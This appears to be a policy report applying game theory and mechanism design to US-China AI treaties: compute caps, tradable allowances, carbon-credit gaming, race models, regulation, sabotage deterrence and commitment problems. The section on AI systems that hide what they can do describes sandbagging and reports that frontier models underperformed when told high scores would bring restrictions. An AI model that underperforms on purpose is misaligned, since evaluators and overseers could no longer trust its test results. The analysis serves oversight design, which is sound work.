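Suppose a treaty caps each country at 80 per cent of the compute it reports when it signs. A country with 100 units that reports honestly has to switch off 20. If it reports 125, its cap is 100 and it switches off nothing. If it reports 150, its cap is 120, so it can expand by a fifth even though the treaty is meant to reduce compute. The other country has the same incentive to over-report.

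An audit deters this only if a country caught lying ends up worse off than an honest one. If a country caught reporting 125 just gets the correct cap of 80, it loses nothing by lying, so the lie is always worth trying. If the penalty is a cap of 60, the country gains 20 units when the lie works and loses 20 when it fails, so honesty is better once the chance of exposure passes 50 per cent. With a penalty cap of 40, honesty is better above 33 per cent.

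Inspectors could insist on seeing the chips, which would stop a country from claiming chips it doesn't have, though it could still hide some. But countries would then have a reason to buy more chips before the count, because each extra chip would raise their cap by 0.8 of a chip. A treaty announced a year in advance could set off a rush to build data centres.

A count from before anyone expected the treaty would be safer, and chip makers' sales records could largely supply it. This works for the same reason as the second-price auction, because a country's own report no longer decides what it gets. A fixed cap for each country would also remove the reason to overstate, but it would give countries a reason to hide chips.

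### Trades that fail because each side bluffs

Inspectors can't measure how much a country values another unit of compute. A treaty could avoid asking by giving countries allowances they can trade, so that compute goes to whoever values it most. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, such trading can't be fully efficient.

In their theorem, a seller owns something that a buyer may want. Each knows only its own value, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No rules can then meet all four of these conditions:

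- The trade happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.
- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither side would rather refuse to take part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

By the revelation principle, this also rules out success through haggling, mediators or any other procedure.

Suppose the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.7. One way to make both honest is to charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value, so that neither can improve its price by lying. The buyer then pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7, so somebody else has to supply the remaining 0.3, which is the entire gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no rules that let every worthwhile trade happen can need less outside money on average.

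Without outside money, the best feasible rules in this example allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The buyer and seller can achieve this by submitting sealed offers and trading at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for about 0.52. A buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55 and they trade, but a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers only about 0.48, so bluffing prevents a trade that could have benefited both.

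The parties trade 28 per cent of the time, although a trade would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. But the trades they miss would have gained them little, so they still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains, and such a market may be well worth having.

Now suppose the United States holds the right to one more large training run, and China might buy it. The United States would exaggerate how much it needs the run, China would play down how much it wants it, and some sales that would benefit both would fall through. How far this matters depends on the theorem's assumptions:

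- **Doubt about whether a trade is worthwhile.** If everybody knew that China valued the run at 0.6 or more and the United States at 0.4 or less, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work.
- **No outside money.** Third countries that benefit from the agreement could subsidise trades.
- **Freedom to refuse.** If both governments bound themselves to the trading rules before learning their own values, full efficiency would be possible.
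- **Only two traders.** The loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join, so a market among many companies would work better than one between two governments.
- **One owner.** Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that full efficiency is possible when the parties start with similar shares. With two parties and the values above, each needs to start with between 21 and 79 per cent. A country that might end up buying or selling doesn't know which way to lie.
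- **Independent values.** Each side's value must not depend on what the other knows.

The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. If the United States were willing to sell a training run, China might suspect that American researchers had found such runs useless. The United States would also be less safe after the sale, depending on what China did with the run. These complications could make trading harder than the example suggests. And a perfectly efficient market would move compute to the country that wanted it most, which could be the one most intent on getting ahead. A treaty would probably have to limit how much any country could buy.

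### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism shows what can happen when payments depend on information that only the recipient has. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere, and could sell the credits to governments and companies that had to meet emissions targets. The payment depended on how much gas the project destroyed, which auditors could measure, and on how much it would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody could observe.

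Some of the projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) explains that making 100 tonnes of the refrigerant produces 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. The gas warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

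At that peak, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €281,000 in credits and cost less than €12,000. A plant with a waste rate of 3 per cent could earn about €8,400 in credits for each tonne of refrigerant it made. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that such credits could be worth more than the cost of making the main product. A plant could therefore profit by making refrigerant that nobody needed, or by running its process badly so that it produced more waste.

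Most producers in rich countries were already destroying HFC-23 voluntarily. The equipment cost a couple of million dollars per plant, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), but buyers had spent billions on the credits. By January 2008, HFC-23 projects had received about 55 per cent of the 103 million credits issued under the mechanism. Just 19 projects eventually received more than 540 million credits.

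The mechanism's board saw the danger early, so it excluded new plants and limited credits according to each plant's past refrigerant output and waste rate, with a maximum waste rate of 3 per cent. But a plant with higher past output could then earn more credits. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some plants had raised production between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set their limits. A country that bought chips just before a treaty counted them would be doing the same thing.

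The limits also didn't make plants run as cleanly as they could. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it.

The clearest evidence comes from Russia, which took part in a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a 2015 study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, who found that waste gas output at Russian chemical plants rose dramatically between 2008 and 2013 without a matching rise in the plants' main products. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* adds that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased gas production to unprecedented levels. Because the same plants behaved differently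 once the safeguards were gone, it is hard to attribute the increase to anything except the credits.

The Russian government could have stopped this but had little reason to. Each credit was deducted from the host country's own emissions allowances, so a country with none to spare would have lost by approving false credits. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed, partly, as Wara notes, because other countries had granted it extra ones to persuade it to join Kyoto. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimated that about three quarters of the credits across the whole scheme probably didn't represent real reductions. The credits may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions.

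In 2011 the Clean Development Mechanism's board cut the waste rate eligible for credits from 3 to 1 per cent. The European Union, the largest buyer, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from May 2013. Nichols reported in *World facing "climate bomb" of super-greenhouse gases* that some producers then threatened to release the gas. HFC-23 emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, according to a campaign group cited in Refindustry's *EIA*. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its members to destroy the gas as far as practicable, but the group found that emissions fell only slightly after that.

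It is less clear how much the original mechanism harmed the climate. The Resources for the Future study found that the mechanism's limits had given some plants too few credits and others too many, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. The credits were still overpriced. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 a credit, so destroying the gas behind all 540 million credits would have cost under €540 million. Wara suggested replacing the market with a fund like the Montreal Protocol's, which pays the cost of a cut instead of the market value of the credits.

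An AI agreement could repeat the mistake by paying companies to cancel training runs. Only the company knows which runs it would have carried out, and it could plan some just to be paid for cancelling them. It would be safer to pay the audited cost of something inspectors can see, such as fitting monitoring devices to chips.

### When honest reports make a race more dangerous

If an agreement collapses into a race, what the parties have learned about each other could make that race more or less safe.

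*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, and a disaster at 0.

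With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x / (1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses its lead divided by e, which is just risky enough that the other team gives up trying to overtake.

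In each case the safety level can't go above 1. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires the other team to be weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also be reckless if they have similar capabilities. Openness is therefore worse in the second row of the table but better in the third, where the teams mind losing less.

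The more capable team always wins in the last two cases. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. Its "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably the better performance wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead after its safety level is subtracted wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95 per cent. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it.

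Luck changes the result because a weak team that can't see how far behind it is may cut corners and win anyway. If it could see the gap, it would have less reason to cut them. In a close race, openness still gives both sides a reason to cut corners, but they gain little from doing so when luck matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, as it would if both sides ran risky tests during the race.

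They illustrate the model with four historical cases, one of which involves misreporting. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force did believe it was far behind, but the United States responded by rushing to build missiles of its own, so the lie helped start an arms race. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

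By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa avoided setting off a race by keeping its nuclear weapons secret, and that the public launch of Sputnik started a space race because the two superpowers were closely matched. Both cases fit the model, but each is a single example, and they differ in many other ways. The missile case is also clearer evidence of faster building than of lower safety.

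The model's results are easier to apply to a race than to a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that states can't choose what to disclose, spy on each other, or make agreements, and they leave all three for later work. Still, the results give a reason to be careful about what an AI agreement requires states to disclose. If the agreement fails, publishing exact capabilities is most likely to backfire when the race is close, and the United States and China may be only months apart. A government could instead report only whether its best model is below an agreed limit, which would reveal much less than its test scores.

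### Regulating companies that know more than the regulator

A regulator has an advantage over a rival government because it can set the terms on which companies enter a market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can use this power to get companies with unsafe systems to stay out voluntarily, without driving away companies whose systems comply. The regulator can't look inside the systems and can only test their behavior on a limited sample of cases.

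In their scheme, a company pays a fee for a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. Suppose the fee is 15 and the most a licence allows a company to earn is 250. If a non-compliant system has at most a 6 per cent chance of passing the test and earning the full amount, and earns nothing if it fails, its owner expects to earn no more than 15 and has no reason to enter. A company whose system passes more often than that expects a profit. The company therefore reveals what it knows by choosing whether to pay the fee.

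Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two kinds of company perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The set of non-compliant test results must also include its own boundary, though this matters less in practice. Many sensible rules do not meet the first condition. Suppose a medical system must be more than 80 per cent accurate for both men and women. One model scores 96 for men and 66 for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each patient to one of them at random scores 81 for both groups and passes, though it has improved neither model. A regulator that rejects the mixture must also reject an honest company with a single model that scores 81 for both groups, because their results look the same.

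The regulator could require a certain average accuracy instead. That rule passes the mathematical test, but both lopsided models in this example average 81, so each would comply on its own. The regulator has to choose between a rule that companies can get round, a rule that excludes some good systems, and a weaker rule that works as written.

One of their experiments used two image classifiers that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to exclude models that used this shortcut. As the number of test images grew, the licence of a model trained to avoid the shortcut reached the maximum value of 250, while an ordinary model's licence was always worth less than the fee of 15.

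Results from bird pictures may not apply to frontier AI. The theorem assumes that companies know whether their systems comply and care only about expected profit, and that the regulator can tie their earnings to test results. A company that wanted to be first to build a very powerful system might pay a fee it would never recover. Testing a sample of cases is also a poor way to find very rare but catastrophic failures.

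### AI systems that hide what they can do

Singh and colleagues treat the company as the party with private information. But the AI system may also behave strategically, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the revelation principle to this case, starting from the fact that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one, so it can pass itself off as any less capable system but never as a more capable one.

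In this example, the designer tests a system and then sets a limit on what it may do, such as how much it may spend. The right amount varies by case between 0 and 1, and the system always prefers to spend more than that by some amount, called its bias. The larger the bias, the lower the limit should be. A limit that depends on the test works only if it never falls as demonstrated capability rises, because otherwise a capable system would fail the test on purpose to get a higher limit.

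Suppose a weak system can spend up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong system can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. If the designer knew which was which, it would let the weak one spend 0.7 and the strong one 0.6. But with those limits, the strong system would pretend to be weak. Bergemann and colleagues show that when more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the designer does best by setting one limit for all systems. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can set a higher limit for the strong system. The strong system then has no reason to hide its ability, and the weak system can't pass the harder test, so the designer does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

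The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set stricter requirements for more capable models, which could give a capable model a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of abilities. The company running the tests may also prefer a low score, since it could then release the model sooner.

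A government under a treaty that restricted only the most capable models would also be tempted to understate what its models can do. Test results can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but they can't rule out that it has more. An agreement that depends on staying below a capability limit therefore needs evidence that the tested party doesn't control, such as training records or findings from independent evaluators working inside the companies.

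They also show that a designer with several AI agents can get them to behave in any way it likes by rewarding each one for accurate reports about the others. This result requires the rewards to be free and unlimited. The numerical scores used to train an AI system may meet this condition, but nothing that one government could offer another does, so the result doesn't extend to two governments, even if each can report on the other by spying.

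Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary and its examples deliberately stylised. They assume that a system acts as if it had stable preferences and that the designer can commit to a policy in advance. In the sandbagging example, whether testing is useless or works perfectly depends on how bias changes with capability. They assume the designer knows this relationship, but nobody yet knows it for real AI systems.

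## Whether threatened responses would be carried out

Detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which two treaties required it to keep demilitarised. France and Britain knew at once, so better inspection would have made no difference. They protested but did not force the troops out.

Under Gan's payoffs, a government that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody responds, whether or not inspectors have found the breakout. The detection threshold of 32 per cent assumes that the rival always responds to a finding by restarting its own programme. If a government thought its rival would respond only half the time, inspectors would have to find 64 per cent of breakouts to deter it. The most monitoring the parties will pay for finds 49 per cent of breakouts, which deters a breakout only if the chance of a response is at least 65 per cent.

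### Retaliation in a repeated game

The standard theory of how rivals keep promises without a court assumes that they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each government decides every year whether to pause or advance, and each pauses until the other advances, then advances forever. Treating Gan's payoffs as yearly amounts is a simplification, but it shows how the theory works. A government that keeps the pause gets 2.5 a year, while one that cheats gets 3.2 in the first year and 1.0 in every later year.

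Let δ be the weight a government gives to each year relative to the year before. The first year then carries 1 − δ of the total weight and all later years together carry δ, so cheating is worth 3.2(1 − δ) + 1.0δ on average. This is the detection expression with δ in place of q, so keeping the pause is better when δ is at least (T − C) / (T − R), or about 0.32.

Most governments would pass this test easily. Even a leader whose weight would otherwise be 0.9 still has a weight of 0.45 if they see a 50 per cent chance of losing office each year and don't care what happens afterwards. With a weight of 0.9, retaliation could take ten years to arrive and still deter cheating.

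### When retaliation comes too late

In the theory, the cheat's advantage ends once the other side retaliates, but an AI breakout might be decisive, leaving the rival unable to catch up or respond. The following calculation is original to this report. Let k be the chance that a breakout becomes decisive within its first year, after which the cheat gets 3.2 forever. Retaliation then works only in the remaining cases, so the condition for cooperation becomes δ × (1 − k) ≥ 0.32.

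| Weight on the future (δ) | Cooperation fails once k passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 65% |
| Almost 1 | 68% |

Patience helps only up to a point, because a patient government also values a permanent victory more. Beyond that point, the parties can only make a decisive breakout less likely, by detecting breakouts sooner or by setting the limit further from the capabilities that would decide the contest.

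### Whether the victim would restart its programme

A country may not want to respond to its rival's breakout even when it has time. In Gan's game, the threat to respond is credible, because a country that learns of the breakout in time gets 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Restarting recovers half of strategic control in the 60 per cent of cases without a catastrophe, which adds 1.2 to the country's payoff. Racing instead of pausing reduces the payoff by 0.6, and the higher risk of catastrophe reduces it by another 0.2 by lowering the value of survival.

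A more dangerous race makes the threat less credible. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, restarting is not worthwhile for a government that puts the risk of catastrophe in a race above 53 per cent. If it puts the risk below about 27 per cent, the threat is credible but the government won't pay for enough monitoring. By this reference's calculation, the deal in Gan's example can start only if both governments put the risk between roughly 27 and 53 per cent.

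This is awkward for supporters of a pause, who often think the risk is higher. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Gan's simulation of a race between two countries gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, restarting would recover only 0.4, less than the extra losses of 0.6. The leader would therefore keep waiting, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

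Gan finds that in this high-risk case the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of the pause, because by then safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement therefore has an earliest date from which it can hold, as well as a latest one. The 6.1-month figure depends on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Whatever the exact date, it matters that the research comes before the threat becomes credible, because a government could do some of it before the pause begins.

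A government could also pass a law that restarts its programme automatically after a finding. That would make the threat more believable, but a false accusation could then set off the race that both sides fear. The government could instead threaten something less dangerous than a race, such as the trade restrictions that Salib proposes.

### Forgiving a violation

After a finding of a violation, both countries expect 1.0 from the race that follows but would get 2.5 by returning to the pause. The violator can apologise and offer more inspections, and the victim gains 1.5 by accepting. Game theorists call this renegotiation. Gan's game leaves out renegotiation because a country that has broken out can't stop.

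Forgiveness benefits both countries once a violation has happened, but expecting it makes violations more attractive. If forgiveness were certain, a caught cheat would return to a payoff of 2.5, so a country would gain by cheating however good the inspectors were. If a caught cheat had an even chance of forgiveness, its expected payoff would be 1.75, and the detection threshold would rise from 32 to 48 per cent. Meeting that threshold takes 0.055 findings a month, just under the 0.0556 that the parties will pay for. So in Gan's example, inspections can deter cheating only if caught cheats are forgiven no more than about half the time.

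One remedy in the theory of repeated games is a punishment that benefits the victim, who then has no reason to call it off. For example, the violator could pause for a year while the victim advances, after which both return to the pause. The victim gets 3.2 that year and the violator gets 0.6, which it accepts to restore the agreement. In the yearly game, this deters cheating if the weight on the future is at least 0.37, slightly above the minimum for permanent retaliation.

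For AI, this remedy would let one country advance alone, which the agreement is supposed to prevent, and the year might be decisive. It would be safer for the violator to hand over chips or accept a lower cap on its compute. The victim would then lose something by forgiving too quickly, and nobody would have to build a more dangerous system.

### When the judges are also the violators

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact shows how forgiveness can work in practice. Its members promised to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of national income. Germany had pushed for the pact in the 1990s because it worried that other countries sharing the euro would overspend. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, monitored the deficits and recommended action, but the members' finance ministers voted on each step towards a fine.

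Germany and France were soon over the limit. According to European Sources Online, the Commission found in November 2003 that Germany had missed a deadline to take corrective measures, and recommended that the ministers require it to end its excessive deficit by 2005. This was the last stage before fines. A country couldn't vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's.

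The proposal didn't get the majority it needed. The ministers instead welcomed the two countries' promises to do better and suspended the proceedings, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France* (2004). The European Central Bank warned the same day of "serious dangers" to the credibility of the rules. Nobody disputed that the deficits were too large, so better monitoring would not have changed the result.

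The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension. The court ruled that the ministers couldn't set the treaty's rules aside and follow an "alternative procedure", according to Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004). But it also accepted that they could decline to act if there was no majority for punishment, according to Arab News' *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*. A German spokesman welcomed the ruling, saying, "There is no automatism in the deficit procedure". Punishment still depended on the ministers' willingness to punish their colleagues.

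There was a reasonable case for leniency, because Germany's economy was stagnating and a fine would have increased its deficit. But each minister also knew that their own country might be next. In 2011 the EU changed the voting so that a fine recommended by the Commission would stand unless a majority rejected it. This made it easier to punish countries, but no more attractive. When Spain and Portugal missed their targets a few years later, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

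A secret AI breakout would threaten a rival far more than a German deficit threatened the Netherlands, so the victim would have a stronger reason to act. But a committee of American and Chinese officials could never outvote the violator, so a treaty that required their joint approval for every response would in effect give the violator a veto. It would be better to let each country respond on its own, within limits agreed beforehand.

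### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

A victim could also attack the rival's project instead of racing against it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states hold back from building superintelligence because they expect their rivals to sabotage any attempt. The three argue that this is already roughly the situation and that governments should work to keep it stable.

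They share Katzke and Futerman's view that a country would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence, whether or not the rival could control it. They expect the country to attack the project rather than wait. It would be able to attack because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understands this expects to lose its project, so it has little reason to start one.

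A rival would escalate in steps, first spying, then secretly corrupting training data or slowing down training, then openly attacking the cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. Physical strikes on data centres would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI would be a further step. To reduce the danger of a wider war, they want governments to make these steps clear in advance, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest off-switches that several countries would control jointly.

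Sabotage could be more credible than a race. Suppose the victim of a breakout attacks its rival's project, with an even chance of returning both countries to Gan's pause. If the attack fails, the victim waits while its rival advances. The victim then expects a payoff of 1.55, minus any loss from escalation, compared with 1.0 from racing. It would prefer sabotage if it expected to lose less than 0.55 from escalation. Since sabotage doesn't require a race, it might also deter breakouts in the early months, when a race would be too dangerous to threaten.

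But sabotage may not hurt the violator enough. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, object that a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. Gan's numbers support this objection. If sabotage stops a country's breakout, the country returns to the pause having wasted at most 0.6 in extra development costs, so it still gets at least 1.9. To deter a breakout, inspectors and saboteurs together would have to stop at least 54 per cent of attempts, compared with 32 per cent under the threat of a race. The 54 per cent figure would be lower if the attack also destroyed chips the country needed for other work.

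It isn't clear that sabotage could stop so many AI projects. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can return to a copy of the model saved before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed progress but never stopped it. MIRI admits that the sample is small, and players in an exercise don't face the real consequences of escalation. If these results are right, though, MAIM would have to rely on wider and more dangerous attacks.

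*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that sabotage can be useful even against a country determined to race, because it forces the country to spend money on protection and could steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but the result would still be a race, though a slower and perhaps safer one, and an agreement to pause needs a threat that prevents racing altogether.

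### What a rival could see, and when it would act

MAIM also depends on a government knowing when to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers could hide data centres or spread training across many sites, and that even a visible project may reveal little about how capable its AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and that most labs have lax security, so a capable intelligence agency could learn a lot.

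Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would itself give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't make a precise threat about activity it can't see without the inspections. MIRI suggests tying the threat to limits that are easier to observe, such as limits on chip production or on the concentration of compute in data centres, although these would delay some of AI's benefits.

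Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs does AI research without human help. Companies may approach this gradually, as AI does a growing share of their research, with no particular day when a rival would feel compelled to act. Wagman reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was already pointing to the acceleration of AI-assisted AI development when he called for a slower pace in September 2026.

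Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But we can't tell how much of that restraint is due to the threat. A vague line also makes it easier to attack a harmless project by mistake.

The most important disagreement is probably about how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. MIRI thinks it could happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. In that case, k in the repeated game would be close to 1, and a threat triggered by the recursion itself would deter almost nobody.

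### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that the country under attack could also make threats. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and an American president who expected this would have less reason to stop.

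*Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, they could be threatened only with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree not to fortify their projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. They want AI companies to protect their models against terrorists, but not against the most capable states. That is a hard line to draw, and an agreement to stay vulnerable would need monitoring and enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, since countries could deliberately increase their ability to monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

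Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which requires a state to be able to strike back after an attack and know who attacked it, whereas MAIM only requires a rival to disable an AI project before it succeeds. This answers the concern that sabotage may be hard to attribute, but not the concern about escalation, because a government that has lost its most valuable AI project can still retaliate.

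MAIM is probably easiest to defend as a backup to an agreement. A government that could disable a rival's secret project would have less to fear from signing a pause, and inspections would make it less likely to attack a harmless data centre. Without an agreement, each government would have to guess what the other was building and what it would tolerate.

### Agreed warning signs

Under Wagman's proposal, governments would act earlier and more gently. The United States and China would agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in compute use.

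In Gan's terms, braking early leaves more time to respond before a breakout becomes decisive, and a race may be safe enough to threaten because the systems are less capable. The parties also don't have to agree now on how fast AI should advance. But many of the signs would first appear inside a company, which could keep them secret. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method, based on intelligence agencies' practice, for spotting early signs of a loss of control. Its team presented the method in Shanghai and Beijing. Shared methods would help, though each government would still have to trust the evidence from the other's companies.

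The two governments would also have to decide which of them must slow down. If only the country whose models show the signs has to, the burden falls mostly on the leader, which then has a reason to hide them. If both have to, neither loses its position, but a country that is behind would have a reason to report warning signs too often.

Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, looks to the Financial Action Task Force for a way to make the brakes enforceable. The task force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and Wagman chaired its risk group. Wagman suggests that countries that comply would gain market access and cooperation, while those that don't would face escalating costs. A coalition such as the G20 would add pressure beyond what the two leading powers could exert on each other.

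Economic penalties are easier to carry out than a race or a missile strike, and easier to reverse after a mistake. But the task force has found it much easier to punish weak countries than strong ones. Its blacklist has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, but it didn't blacklist Russia, although Ukraine asked it to. The United States and China, both members, would be even harder to punish.

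The Carnegie Endowment judged in July 2026 that binding agreements between the two countries "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet. It recommended parallel tracks, in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This approach needs no threats, but it can deliver only the restraint each government would choose anyway. It could support better testing and security, but under Gan's payoffs it could not support a pause.

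## Whether an agreement lasts as AI capabilities grow

An agreement can pass every test when two governments sign it and still fail because one of them expects to be much stronger later. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and costly fight. They may miss it because each has private information and a reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, where a state can't bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it.

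### How a shift in power breaks a deal

Suppose two states share an income of 10 a year. Either can start a war. The winner keeps all the income for good, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it. State A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year. State B is growing, so from next year A's chance would be only 30 per cent.

A and B would both do better with a permanent split of 6 a year for A and 4 for B than with a war now, which is worth 5.6 a year to A and 2.4 to B. But next year B could get 5.6 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 4, and A could keep at most 4.4. Even if B gave A all 10 this year to keep the peace, A would average only 4.96 a year, assuming it gives each year nine tenths of the weight of the year before. That is less than the 5.6 A can get from war, so A attacks now.

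If A's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, A would not attack, because peace could leave it with as much as 6.4 on average. In this example, A attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below about 39 per cent. Powell (2006) traces several of the commitment problems that Fearon describes, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack, to the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts too far and too fast for the parties to compensate each other.

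*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state builds it. A state that is about to become overwhelmingly strong can promise to share the benefits, but nobody could enforce the promise. A pause is meant to prevent that shift in power, which requires it to hold back every source of power that matters, including those that don't show in the countries' best models.

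### Plan A and its authors' doubts

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, the proposal that Gan tests, in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not acted.

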